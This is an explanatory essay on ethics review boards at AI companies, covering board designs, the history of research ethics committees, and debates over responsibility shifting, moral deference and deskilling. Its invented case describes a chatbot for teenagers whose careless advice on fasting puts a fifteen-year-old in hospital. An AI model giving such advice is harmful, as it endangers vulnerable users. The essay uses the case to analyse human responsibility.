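# Ethics Review Boards for AI Companies and the Responsibility of Their Staff

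## What AI ethics review boards are and what the worry about them is

An ethics review board is a group of people who examine an organisation's projects or policies on ethical grounds and advise or rule on them. At a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), the board might look at a plan to sell face recognition to the police, the data behind a hiring tool, or whether a new chatbot is ready for release. CMS's *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), an early guide from an international law firm, suggests a long list of duties: setting policy, auditing current and proposed uses of AI, examining research proposals, running training, handling complaints, and even deciding how the company uses the technology. Real boards take on some of these duties, and which ones they take on varies a good deal.

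### How boards differ

Some boards are made up of company employees. Microsoft's AETHER committee brings together senior staff from engineering, research, consulting and legal departments to advise on the company's AI products. Others are made up of outsiders, like the panel at DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's London AI laboratory. The panel first met in June 2016 and planned to publish a statement of its findings every year. The German software company SAP has both outside advisers, who review high-risk uses of AI, and an internal committee that works alongside them, according to the Swiss business school IMD.

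External review means review by people whom the company neither employs nor directs, though it may pay them and they may work closely with it. In *Ethics as a service*, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) count a board as independent if none of its members is an employee, but they also want members to have access to the company's documents, data and code, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary.

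Boards also differ in how much power they have. A company can reject an advisory board's advice but must follow a binding board's rulings. Wade and Yokoi (2022), writing for managers, say that no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up largely of outsiders. Meta has done so in a narrow area, by letting its Oversight Board make binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up on Facebook and Instagram. The drug company Merck takes a middle course, since its leaders may reject the advice of their digital ethics panel but must then explain the decision in writing.

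Boards also differ in what they review and when. The Oversight Board reviews posts that users have already published. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, set up an outside board in 2018, and the board's early advice led the company to rethink several ventures while they were still plans. Digital Catapult, a British body that supports start-ups, has an independent board that wrote a general framework of principles and questions. Its members also discuss products with individual start-ups. Some boards have little chance to review anything. Google closed its outside council in 2019 within weeks of announcing it.

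### Where the model came from

The familiar precedent is the research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, which must approve research on human subjects before it begins. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces its history. The US National Institutes of Health had a few such committees before the Second World War for high-risk work such as cancer studies, but the system grew in response to scandals. Nazi and Japanese crimes in the name of research led to the Nuremberg Code. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher described a series of harmful experiments in mainstream medicine. The public then learned of the Tuskegee study, whose researchers had followed the course of syphilis in Black men for forty years with no outside evaluation. In 1991 US federal agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared regulation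 that requires review. By September 2019, 11,913 IRBs were registered with the government.

The Common Rule requires each institutional review board to have at least five members, including one with no tie to the institution. Members must have no conflict of interest in the study they review. But the board is still the institution's own committee, so it is less external than people who cite it as a model for AI sometimes suppose.

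Most AI products never go before such a committee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2021) covers research on human subjects that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. *Lesson 2*, a training course from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), divides the test into three questions, in this order: whether the activity is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge"; whether it involves human subjects; and whether an exemption applies. A federally funded hospital trial of a diagnostic AI would need approval. A company that tests its own chatbot with its own money to decide whether to ship it usually falls outside the rule for lack of federal funding alone. Often the testing doesn't count as research either, because the company wants to know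 about one product. Even when a committee does review a study, the approval criteria that Jordan lists concern risks to the people in the study, not to the customers who use the product afterwards.

Companies that wanted ethical review of AI therefore had to set it up for themselves, which also meant that they chose its terms.

### Why anyone wanted outsiders

The most obvious reason is money, since staff who review their employer's product have a financial stake in the result. Morley and colleagues see real promise in internal audit, but concede that internal auditors may find it hard to stay objective, especially while companies have little incentive to look closely at technologies that are "both profitable and powerful". They also describe a subtler problem, which is that developers who choose their own ethical tests can pick whichever definition of fairness or explanation lets their product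 pass.

A company can miss problems without acting in bad faith. Wade and Yokoi think a board is useful partly because it brings up issues the business has overlooked. This seems right, since a team of engineers in their thirties may not know how a fifteen-year-old talks about food at two in the morning.

The remaining reason is distrust. Jordan reports a fear that professional self-interest puts AI researchers out of step with the public, and compares it with the fears that produced the older committees. CMS lists public trust first among the benefits, followed by the trust of the company's own employees. This is the weakest of the reasons, because trust is worth having only if the board deserves it. A board that reassures the public while the company carries on as before is ethics washing, which means using ethical language or bodies to look responsible without changing conduct.

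### The worry

Some critics think even an honest and competent board may harm the people whose work it reviews. Morley and colleagues warn that external audits and fully external boards risk "ethically desensitising, de-skilling, and de-responsabilising company employees". Internal audit, they argue, would instead force companies to make their own critical choices and take explicit responsibility for them. They give this warning in part of one sentence and offer no data for it. The work they cite there, Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016), is a philosophical argument about how to allocate responsibility across networks of people and machines. Floridi is also a co-author of the warning and chaired Digital Catapult's board at the time, so it does not come from people hostile to boards. They go on to propose a division of labour between a board and the staff.

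CMS had raised a similar concern three years earlier, listing the risk of "shifting the burden of AI ethics away from others within the enterprise" as a drawback of boards, along with cost and management time. CMS was writing about boards of every kind, including internal ones. If the burden shifts because a special group now handles ethics, it could shift to an internal committee as easily as to a board of outsiders.

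Wade and Yokoi go further than either, suggesting that a company might do without a board, train all its staff to handle ethical choices and hire people partly for that ability, "rather than outsourcing ethical responsibility". If a company does have a board, the board's most important job may be to prepare the business to work without it.

### A chatbot for teenagers

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "responsibility", which has several meanings that an invented case helps to separate. A team of twelve builds a chatbot for users aged thirteen to seventeen and sends a report of its safety tests to a board of five outsiders, one of them a child psychologist. The board meets twice, asks for some changes and approves the product. The company's head of product signs off the release. Four months later, a fifteen-year-old girl who has been confiding in the chatbot about her eating follows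 its advice on fasting and ends up in hospital. The case raises the question of what each party owed, and to whom.

Before the release, the team, the head of product and the board members all had a duty to take care. The team owed it to teenagers to think about how they would really use the product and to test for that, and it owed the board a complete file. The head of product owed the team enough time for testing, and owed future users a decision made on proper grounds. The board members owed those users a careful reading of the file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that people often use the phrase in everyday speech to refer to an obligation, which is the sense meant here. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this active responsibility.

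After the harm, the girl's parents can ask why the company released the chatbot. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify such a decision to others. It falls first on the head of product, who is the decision owner, meaning the named person who made the decision and must answer for it. The board members must also explain their approval, at least to the company. Explaining a decision does not require admitting fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people should want to be able to explain their actions, since this is part of making sense of what they do and of living with others.

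Blame requires more, since on the usual view a person deserves it only for wrongdoing, and only if they had intention, knowledge or control. A single fact can therefore change who is to blame. If a tester had seen the chatbot's answers become careless in long conversations and the team left this out of the file, the board members have an excuse but the team does not. If the finding was on page nine and the board passed over it, both groups are open to blame, and so is the head of product if she read that page.

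Courts decide legal liability, which does not always follow blame. Under strict liability, a party may have to pay for harm without having been at fault. A contract might also protect board members from paying for a bad mistake even when they were at fault.

In practice, someone can be responsible in one of the four senses but not another, and the senses can even work against each other. Van de Poel and Sand (2018) point out in *Varieties of responsibility* that blaming innovators for product failures makes them less willing to learn from the defects and to take responsibility for what comes next. So a claim that the board "took responsibility" for the chatbot should specify which sense it means. The company could remain fully liable while the twelve people on the team stopped feeling that the girl's safety was their job.

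### Three separate claims

That last possibility is a responsibility shift, the claim that review moves moral responsibility, or the sense of it, from those who act to those who review. Whether responsibility itself can move is a moral question that no survey will settle, but we can study whether people's *sense* of it moves. A likely mechanism is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others share the duty to act. Evidence that teams expecting a review run fewer safety tests of their own, or raise fewer doubts, than similar teams expecting none would support the claim. Evidence that they test as much or more, perhaps because they know they will have to defend the results, would count against it. But the total amount of care matters more than the team's share, since a team that drops a test because the board will run a better one has done less, yet the teenagers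 may be safer.

Moral deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to notice and reason about ethical problems. The term comes from an older debate about machinists and artisans, whose craft knowledge lost its value as factories automated, while new kinds of skilled work appeared elsewhere. Deskilling takes time, so an afternoon in a laboratory cannot show it. A test could give staff who have worked under review for years an unfamiliar case to assess without a board's help. If they missed problems that they once caught, or that comparable colleagues still catch, that would be evidence of deskilling. If they did as well or better, that would be evidence against it. They could do so because writing submissions and answering a psychologist's questions is also practice. Poor performance alone proves little, since some engineers may never have learned to spot such problems.

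Disempowerment is the loss of the power or standing to act on one's own ethical judgement at work. The claim that a board disempowers staff gains support if the chatbot team's lead could delay a launch before the board existed and cannot now, or if managers answer her doubts with "the board has cleared it". It loses support if staff use the board's findings to win arguments that they used to lose. CMS lists as one benefit of a board that it gives employees a central place to take proposals and questions, which would give them more influence if the board listens to them.

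Any one of these can be true without the others. An engineer may see the danger in the chatbot's long conversations and feel a duty to stop the launch, but no longer have the power to do so. Her head of product might have full authority and be good at spotting problems, but not bother to look because five outsiders are looking on his behalf. A third colleague could be conscientious and have the final say, but after six years of filling in the board's form, notice only the problems it covers.

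All three also need a comparison with a company that has no board, or with the same company before it had one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an "active responsibility gap", in which people who design or use AI are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations. Their example is engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits, and it does not involve an ethics board. They also recall the older "problem of many hands", in which so many people in a large organisation contribute to an outcome that it can be hard to blame any of them fairly. A company with hundreds of people working on a chatbot already has that problem, so finding it in a company with a board is not evidence that the board caused it.

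## Can moral responsibility be handed to a reviewer?

Critics of ethics boards seldom fully explain why a company should take explicit responsibility for its own choices, but the argument can be pieced together from their writing. The company knows its product better than anyone else, controls whether it goes on sale, and takes the profit. A reviewer sees only the work that the company shows. A reviewer's approval therefore cannot discharge the company's duty to the people who use the product, and the company should say openly that the duty is its own.

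Morley and colleagues reach this conclusion because they are concerned about what review does to employees, while Wade and Yokoi reach it because of practical problems with boards. Members paid by a company may be reluctant to criticize it, and a company that keeps the board's discussions secret invites suspicion that the board is a token. Many companies also set up a board hastily after a controversy. Wade and Yokoi think a strong ethical culture avoids all of these problems, though they name no company that has built one.

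### Testing the premises

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) sets out the usual test for moral responsibility. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped to cause it, and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. So the argument should start with knowledge and control.

The company knows more than the board about the product, but often not about the harm it can do. In the invented case of the chatbot for teenagers, the team of twelve had the logs of every test conversation, while the board had a file. But the child psychologist on the board knew how a girl with an eating disorder hides it, and perhaps nobody at the company did. This doesn't excuse the company, because on Thompson's account ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive is responsible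 if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she didn't foresee the exact one. Anyone who sells fifteen-year-olds a chatbot to confide in should know that some of them will talk to it about food.

How much control a company keeps depends on what the board can order. If the board is only advisory, the company keeps all of it. A board with a veto can stop a release but can't require one. The head of product can still decline to release a product the board has approved, so she can't claim that the approval forced her to release it. The company has a better excuse when the board can order it to act. If Meta's Oversight Board tells the company to restore a post, and someone then comes to harm because of the post, Meta can fairly say that it had no choice, though this excuse is weakened by the fact that Meta set up the board and agreed to obey it.

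Making money from a product does not show that a company did anything wrong, so profit is a better reason to hold the company liable to pay for harm than to blame it. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), a study of the conditions under which nobody can answer for an AI system, lists four familiar barriers to accountability. One is "ownership without liability", in which a company claims the benefits of its AI and disclaims the harms. That seems unfair whether or not a board approved the system. Profit also gives the company a motive to judge its product too favorably.

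A company can widen the reviewer's partial view by opening its code, records and staff to the board. Thompson doubts that this access can ever make the view complete. Overseers learn an organisation's habits largely from experience inside it and from friends who pass on information, and the more they depend on such friends, the less independent they are. A board of real outsiders will probably always know less than the team.

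So the argument succeeds, but it proves less than its supporters tend to want. Approval does not end the company's duty of care or its duty to explain itself, but it can change how much blame the company deserves. Suppose the team had reported the careless answers in long conversations, and the psychologist had studied them, judged for good reasons that a fix was enough, and turned out to be wrong. The head of product would still have to answer to the girl's parents, but she would deserve much less blame than if she had asked nobody. The argument also doesn't show that review makes a company worse, since a company can take full responsibility for its decision and still want five outsiders to look at the product first.

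### Is responsibility a fixed quantity?

Saying that a board "takes" responsibility from a company suggests that the company is left with less of it. Some things do work this way. If a court awards the girl's family £400,000, whatever the board's insurer pays reduces what the company owes. Power to decide is limited in the same way, since a board can gain a veto only if somebody else loses the power to release the product alone.

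A team remains fully responsible for its work when a board reviews it. Suppose the tester's finding was on page nine of the file. The team should have fixed the fault before sending the file, and the board should have asked about page nine. If either had done so, the girl would have been safe. Each lapse therefore fully meets the ordinary test of a cause, which is that the harm would not have happened without it. The board also did wrong, but that does not lessen what the team did wrong.

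Responsibility is harder to assign when the harm would have happened anyway. Thompson calls "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" the excuse from alternative cause. He thinks it is more common in official life than in private life because it is more often true in organisations. An engineer can say that the board would have passed the chatbot whatever she wrote, and a board member can say that the company would have released it whatever he advised. But if the excuse works for one person, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible. Thompson avoids this by following the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and asking whether the act would have been necessary if no other sufficient act had been present. For example, if two executives each have full power to release a product and both sign on the same afternoon, neither signature was necessary. But each would have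 been necessary without the other, so both executives caused the release.

The total blame can also fall. If the team and the board both took proper care and the chatbot failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, nobody deserves blame. Thompson finds that disasters on the scale of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cause more harm than we can fairly blame on individuals, even when we add their faults together.

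Adding a reviewer does not reduce anyone else's share of responsibility. One proposal for the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible, is therefore to add overseers. They help if each has a defined job and an independent position. People may still feel less responsible when a reviewer is involved, which is a question for experiments.

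### The company and its members

The argument is about the company's responsibility, and it isn't obvious what that is beyond the responsibility of the people who work there. Thompson's first work on the problem of many hands, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), was about government. The usual answers to the problem assign responsibility by a person's place in the hierarchy or to the group as a whole. He thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person had caused and chosen.

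In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that we can properly hold corporations responsible for what they do because they are "conversable" agents, roughly agents that others can reason with and hold to their word. In 2007 he had made the bolder claim that a group may be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is.

Pettit and Christian List worked on a voting puzzle that shows how this might happen. Three executives have to decide whether to release the chatbot. Their rule is to release it if the testing was thorough, the filter for talk about dieting works, and the benefit to users outweighs the remaining risk. They settle each question by majority vote.

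| | Was the testing thorough? | Does the filter work? | Does the benefit outweigh the risk? | So release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Executive B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

All three executives think the company should hold the chatbot back. But each question passes by two votes to one, so the company releases it. Outsiders can challenge the company's stated grounds, but no single executive accepts all of them. Anyone who wants to dispute the view that the chatbot was ready has to argue with the company, because none of the executives holds that view.

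Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that Thompson and Pettit are both "too quick" to find shortfalls in individual responsibility, and they attribute the mistake mainly to method. The voting case gives their reply some support, because each executive could foresee the result and could have refused to go along with it, and somebody chose the rule. Thompson's later work similarly holds that people who know a procedure is bad, and have the power to change it, are responsible for leaving it in place.

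He also doubts that it matters much whether a company is really a moral agent. Either way, a government can fine it, the public can condemn it, and its individual members bear the consequences. He objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible. His example is the September 11 commission, which chose not to assign individual blame. It listed a "failure of imagination" among the causes and wrote sentences such as "Information was not shared", so nobody could tell whose job needed to be redesigned.

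Responsibility can be lost in a company as easily as in a review board. Nguyen and colleagues borrow the term "accountability sink" for a structure that absorbs blame until no one has to answer for it. A company creates one when it announces that it takes full responsibility for its chatbot without saying who decided what. Naming someone is not enough either, because the person with formal responsibility for a system may have no authority to intervene, which the same researchers call "nominal responsibility". They found only six passages about it, three in published papers and three in interviews with 27 AI professionals, which is enough to show that it happens but not how common it is.

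### Taking the board's word for it

If the duty does stay with the company, its staff might still carry it out by getting the right answer from the board and acting on it. Whether this is good enough is a question about moral deference, which means accepting someone else's verdict on a moral matter instead of working it out oneself.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure moral testimony". An example is a friend's bare statement that it is wrong to eat animals. Many philosophers find it odd to simply take her word for this, though not to trust her about whether animals can suffer or to talk the question over with her. Hills thinks that if you took her word, you would lack moral understanding, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, explain it in her own words,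 draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar but not identical case. These abilities take practice, so a friend can't pass them on in a sentence as she could a fact.

The less a board explains its approval, the closer that approval is to pure testimony. If the chatbot team hears only "approved, with a two-hour limit on conversations", it can add the limit without learning why it is needed. The psychologist might instead explain that girls who are starving themselves tend to talk longest late at night, by which time the chatbot's answers have become careless. The team would then understand the reason for the limit and might notice if a new memory feature brought the same danger back.

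Hills thinks that deference also deprives the action of moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. McGrath (2026), in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, defends much the same explanation of why deference troubles people. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, is more concerned with character, since a person can accept a verdict without gaining the feelings and motives that would accompany it in a good person. But he grants that young children must defer to become moral agents, and that ordinary adults should defer when time is short and doing nothing would have dire consequences.

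Moral worth matters less in governing a company than in judging a person. The girl would have been just as safe with a chatbot from a team that was only doing as the board told it. The more practical case for understanding is that the board met twice, while the team made decisions every day. Team members chose the training examples, the wording of the refusals and what counted as a failed test. The board will never see most of these choices, so they depend on what the team understands.

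Defenders of deference think the worry rests on badly chosen examples. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, discusses a man who telephones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if doing so would ruin an expensive suit. His call disturbs us because he doesn't already know the answer. Most moral advice is different. A couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding do well to ask a friend, because the friend, unlike them, doesn't stand to gain from either answer. Sliwa adds that some people are better than others at particular moral distinctions, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays, and that a learner who relies on the doctor may improve. Both reasons apply to the chatbot company, which has a financial interest in the answer and has no child psychologist.

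Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argues that we have a duty to reduce our risk of wronging other people, and that relying on someone else's judgement does this when it is more reliable than ours. McGrath also addresses a more dismissive reply from Williamson (2025), who regards the unease about deference as a parochial taste for autonomy.

In practice the two sides would give a company similar advice, and neither has any reason to want a board that issues verdicts without giving its reasons. Hills accepts that some people without full moral understanding do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, so she considers deference less than ideal but not always wrong. Sliwa hopes that the person who defers will learn.

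### Lost skills and divided roles

If moral understanding comes with practice, it may fade without practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling, and first applied the idea to soldiers. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor 2013) deals with autonomous systems in war, while *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor 2014) covers automated weapons, new media and social robots. Vallor considered the effects ambiguous because the same technologies could also help people develop moral skills, though she did not think market and cultural forces were pushing in that direction.

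None of her cases involves a committee, so applying her argument to review boards takes some care. A weapon that chooses its own targets leaves the soldier with no targeting decisions to practise on, but a team that answers a board's questions is still practising moral judgement, unless it leaves the paperwork to a compliance officer. Critics have also accused research ethics committees of causing deskilling, and those committees have a much longer record to examine.

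In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) disagrees with Vallor and argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. Applied to a company, this would bring deskilling close to disempowerment. Whether engineers had become less sensitive to moral problems would matter less than whether anyone at the company could still stop a launch.

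In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1999) imagines J, a man who schedules trains in a society that defines each role and its responsibilities unusually sharply. As a young man, J was curious about what the trains carried, and his superiors taught him that this was not his business. Later the trains carry munitions, and then Jews on their way to extermination camps. J says afterwards that he did not know and that it was not for someone in his position to know. MacIntyre argues that people like J still share responsibility for what they fail to see, because they take an active part in keeping their lives divided between separate roles.

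MacIntyre criticizes the way modern societies divide up people's lives, and he does not discuss ethics boards. An engineer who says "that's a question for the board" is in a very different position from J. She may mean that the board decides, which could be true. But if she means that she needn't know what the chatbot says to a hungry girl at two in the morning, she is offering J's defense, and the board's existence doesn't make it any stronger.

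### Responsible employees and an irresponsible company

J is partly responsible for his failing. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk, argues that a company can act recklessly even if almost everyone in it is decent and would prefer that it didn't.

A company can't lose more than everything it has, so financially the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. Suppose it must choose between a gamble that has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, and a cautious option that is certain to lose it 20% of its market share. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, the gamble costs it 10% of its value on average and the cautious option costs it 20%, so a company that cared only about money would gamble.

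Its employees would presumably object, but the essay describes several ways their objections might have no effect. If the true risk is 10% but people's estimates vary widely, a company that hires only people with low estimates will have a staff who sincerely believe the gamble is safe. If the company replaces anyone who dissents with someone who complies, a lone objector loses her job and changes nothing, even though the employees could stop the plan by acting together. The company might also divide up what people know. If seeing the danger takes three facts, and each is known only to one of three teams that rarely talk, nobody sees it. No executive has to plan any of this, because competition favours companies whose habits happen to increase profits.

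The essay offers these mechanisms as proof that such a company is possible, but it contains no observations from inside a real one. An OpenAI employee gives some in a reply, though they are one person's impressions. The employee calls selective hiring "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave under the stress, and reports that colleagues do justify their work by saying that someone else would do it. The employee thinks keeping information in compartments is probably not a big factor, because teams in large companies fail to talk to each other without anyone arranging it, and getting them to talk is often not enough to change what they do. Another commenter thinks the essay overlooks a belief that is at least as important, and common among employees, that a worse company would gain power if theirs went under.

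The essay gives companies a reason not to rely on culture alone. A company that hires for ethical ability, as Wade and Yokoi suggest, also decides what counts as ability, and the staff it picks may share its blind spots. Outsiders would help if the company did not pick them in the same way, but most companies choose their own boards. A named decision owner does little to reduce the threat of dismissal, because the company can replace her too. A binding board whose members the company could not remove would be harder to get around.

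Clearer ownership does help when knowledge is scattered. Somebody needs the right and the duty to put A, B and C together, and an insider can do this better than five people who read the file the company sends them. So on balance I read *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* as a case for outside review, with someone inside the company responsible for putting the scattered knowledge together.

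The argument has two weaknesses. The financial reasoning fits extinction much better than ordinary harm, since a company whose chatbot puts teenagers in hospital faces lawsuits and loses customers, which gives it some reason to listen when staff object. The employees may also be less responsible than the title suggests. Those who comply because a replacement would have complied rely on the excuse from alternative cause, which Thompson rejects. The essay itself advises against complying, because the company would lose time finding a replacement, who would probably be less skilled.

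### Judging one's own case

The most serious objection to explicit company responsibility comes from an old principle of justice, that nobody should be the judge in their own case. If taking responsibility means that the head of product decides whether her own product is safe enough to sell, the person with the most to gain makes the judgement. Good intentions don't solve this problem because, as Sliwa points out, people who suspect that they are biased seldom know by how much, and may overcorrect. They need to ask someone who does not share their interest.

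Thompson gives an example from the Gulf oil spill. One US agency had to both encourage offshore drilling and make sure it was safe. It granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations. Some of its senior officials were far too close to the industry, but Thompson thinks promoting drilling would probably have overshadowed safety even without the corruption. The government later split the agency into three. A head of product has the same two jobs if they must both ship the chatbot and certify it.

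His account of the 2007 financial crisis shows how outside review can fail. Investors relied on outside credit rating agencies to judge how risky a security was. But the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings, and an agency that refused to give high ratings could expect to lose the client. In the year before the collapse, rating these securities brought in nearly half the revenue of Moody's, one of the largest agencies. The agencies gave their highest rating to some of the riskiest securities on the market. A company that picks and pays its own ethics board recreates much of this arrangement.

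One reply to the objection is to separate the judgement from the decision. Companies already do this with their accounts. An outside auditor gives an opinion on them, but the directors remain responsible for them. At the chatbot company, the five outsiders would state in writing whether they thought the product safe enough, and why. The head of product would then make and sign the decision, and explain herself if she went against them. She could not say the board had decided, and the public would not have to rely on her opinion alone.

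I think this reply is right, but it removes only part of the difficulty. If the head of product can overrule the board, she still makes the final decision in her own case, although a bad decision will be harder to defend. Preventing this requires giving the board a veto, which makes the board responsible for what it blocks. If it blocks a chatbot that would have helped lonely teenagers, it is responsible for that loss. A release, however, needs the agreement of both the board and the head of product, and she owes the users as much care in giving hers as she would if there were no board.

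Someone would also have to check the board, and someone else would have to check that person. Thompson thinks a higher body can avoid this regress if its task differs from that of the body below it. In 2010 the US Senate adopted a proposal of this kind for credit ratings, though Congress dropped it from the final law. Banks would still have paid agencies to rate their securities, but an independent board would have chosen the agency for each new issue, so that banks could not shop around for the rating they wanted.

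## Research ethics committees and the judgement of researchers

For most of the twentieth century, American medical researchers usually decided for themselves whether their studies were ethical. Since the 1970s, committees have had to approve much of this work before it starts. Some critics of the committees, who have had about fifty years to collect evidence, say that review dulls the judgement of the people whose work goes through it. Morley and colleagues make the same complaint about boards at AI companies.

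### When researchers judged for themselves

The Tuskegee study shows how badly self-regulation could go. The US Public Health Service began it in 1932 with 399 Black men who had syphilis and 201 who did not. The official account is *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which later ran the study. Researchers told the men they were treating them for "bad blood" and did not offer them penicillin, although it was the treatment of choice by 1943. The study was known within the profession. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a foundation that paid for burials so that families would agree to autopsies, notes in a timeline of its involvement (2022) that two journals, including the Fund's own, published an article on the men's life expectancy in 1954.

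Some people inside the US Public Health Service objected to the Tuskegee syphilis study. Peter Buxtun raised concerns with the head of the responsible CDC division in 1966, and in 1969 the agency's director convened a panel to review it. Most of the panel's members were CDC researchers, and one worked for the Milbank Memorial Fund. They recommended that the study continue. Buxtun leaked the story, the Associated Press published it in July 1972, and the government appointed a new panel, which found the study "ethically unjustified". The study ended that November.

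The Tuskegee study did get some review, but mostly from colleagues of the people who ran it. The case is therefore a better argument for outside review than for review in general. It also shows that staff can lack power even when no ethics board has taken it from them, since Buxtun saw the problem clearly but could do nothing about it through official channels.

Henry Beecher's examples suggested that unethical research extended beyond Tuskegee. *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* (Harkness, Lederer and Wikler) describes how he made them public. In 1965 he told a group of journalists that ethical breaches in experiments on people were "by no means rare, but are almost, one fears, universal". He gave eighteen examples, many from leading medical schools and hospitals, and admitted that past work in his own laboratory was open to criticism too. Some colleagues accused him of bad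 manners for saying this in public. One major journal rejected a longer version, and another printed it in 1966 with 22 examples. The American College of Surgeons (2022) credits him with disproving a widespread belief that American researchers already behaved ethically without oversight. His examples show that abuse happened at the best institutions and that good journals published the results, though 22 cases chosen by one man can't show how common it was.

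Beecher did not want committees. He thought the best protection for a research subject was an intelligent, conscientious and compassionate investigator, and in a 1958 paper he blamed most breaches on "ignorance or thoughtlessness". His friend Jay Katz, an ethicist at Yale, thought this left subjects with too little protection, according to the magazine Proto (2011). Katz seems to be right, because a thoughtless researcher doesn't know when to stop and think, so somebody else has to raise the ethical questions.

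In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, and the federal health department began to require committee review of the human studies it supported.

This history is the strongest evidence against relying on professional conscience alone, but much weaker evidence that committees work. Pollock (2012) points out in *Procedure versus process* that Nazi doctors experimented within a system of regulated research, and that abuses continued after professional bodies wrote detailed guidelines.

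### The case against institutionalised distrust

In 2014 Linus Johnsson, Stefan Eriksson, Gert Helgesson and Mats Hansson argued that the system of ethics guidelines, committees and consent procedures could damage the researchers it regulates. They call this system "institutionalised distrust". They argue that past atrocities justify it only if it is a necessary or efficient way to prevent new ones, and they see several reasons to doubt that it is.

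They also think ethics review depends on the researcher's competence and integrity, even though it calls those qualities into question. A committee reads a plan, but the researcher carries it out, and she needs both qualities to treat people decently along the way. More guidelines won't make up for a lack of either, because a person already needs moral judgement to apply a guideline well.

Their most serious criticism is that distrust may erode this competence. Researchers may come to notice only the issues the system covers. They may follow rules only to get approval, without understanding their purpose, which Johnsson and colleagues call moral heteronomy. In time they may stop thinking of research ethics as part of their own work. Johnsson had given a similar warning in his 2013 thesis on biobanks, which store human samples and data for research. Uppsala University quotes him as saying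 that too much trust in the system could "alienate researchers to ethics".

Segerdahl, a philosopher who edits *The Ethics Blog*, reads Johnsson and colleagues as objecting to the habit of responding to every new scandal with more detailed rules and tighter control. They do not want to abolish review. Segerdahl suggests that people who design a system so that it never has to rely on anyone's judgement give researchers no help in using theirs, and that the researchers' judgement then becomes as unreliable as the designers feared.

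Johnsson and colleagues hold that the possible long-term harm from a decline in moral competence far outweighs the harm from researchers' short-term misconduct. Their argument is coherent, but evidence is needed on how fast competence declines, if it does, and how much misconduct committees prevent. And if, as they say, review works badly when researchers lack integrity, leaving those researchers to regulate themselves would work worse.

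### How a form might dull judgement

An ethics form draws researchers' attention to the questions on it. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that approval in advance encourages researchers to believe that ethics is "done" once they have filled in the paperwork correctly. Some of the group have sat on committees that seemed more worried about apostrophes than about the ethical problems in the research.

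Committee members can be just as narrow-minded. The anthropologist Cris Shore (2024) wanted to interview ministers, judges and military officers about constitutional reform. The committee asked how he would keep them from feeling coerced into taking part, though the interviewers were two academics and some master's students. The question makes sense when doctors recruit their own patients, but it is odd to ask it about judges. When Shore proposed to study industrial relations at universities, a committee asked how he would "ensure that you don't see things that were not specified" in his proposal.

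The pressure to get approval could also do damage by teaching researchers how to pass review, and possibly nothing about the people in their studies. Shore describes forms that often run to more than thirty pages, and committees that point out faults but prefer not to supply the answers. Some researchers call the process a "guessing game". Applicants learn which phrases committees like and shape their methods to fit. In *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines*, one social scientist talks of abandoning experiments at the mere thought that a board would refuse them.

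The same pressure could also improve judgement. Dawson and colleagues accept that researchers may take ethics more seriously when they know that outsiders will read the plan. The effect depends mainly on whether researchers respond to scrutiny by thinking harder or by wording the plan more cleverly, and this could easily vary from one researcher to the next. Most of the complaints come from social scientists, and surveys that Shore cites found that ethnographers have the hardest time with committees, which often work from a medical model. Their testimony is therefore a poor guide to how a cancer researcher responds.

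Shore also explicitly claims that regulation sometimes shifts responsibility for ethical conduct to the committee, which then has a reason to extend its control over research methods. This is an experienced researcher's opinion, and he gives no figures to support it.

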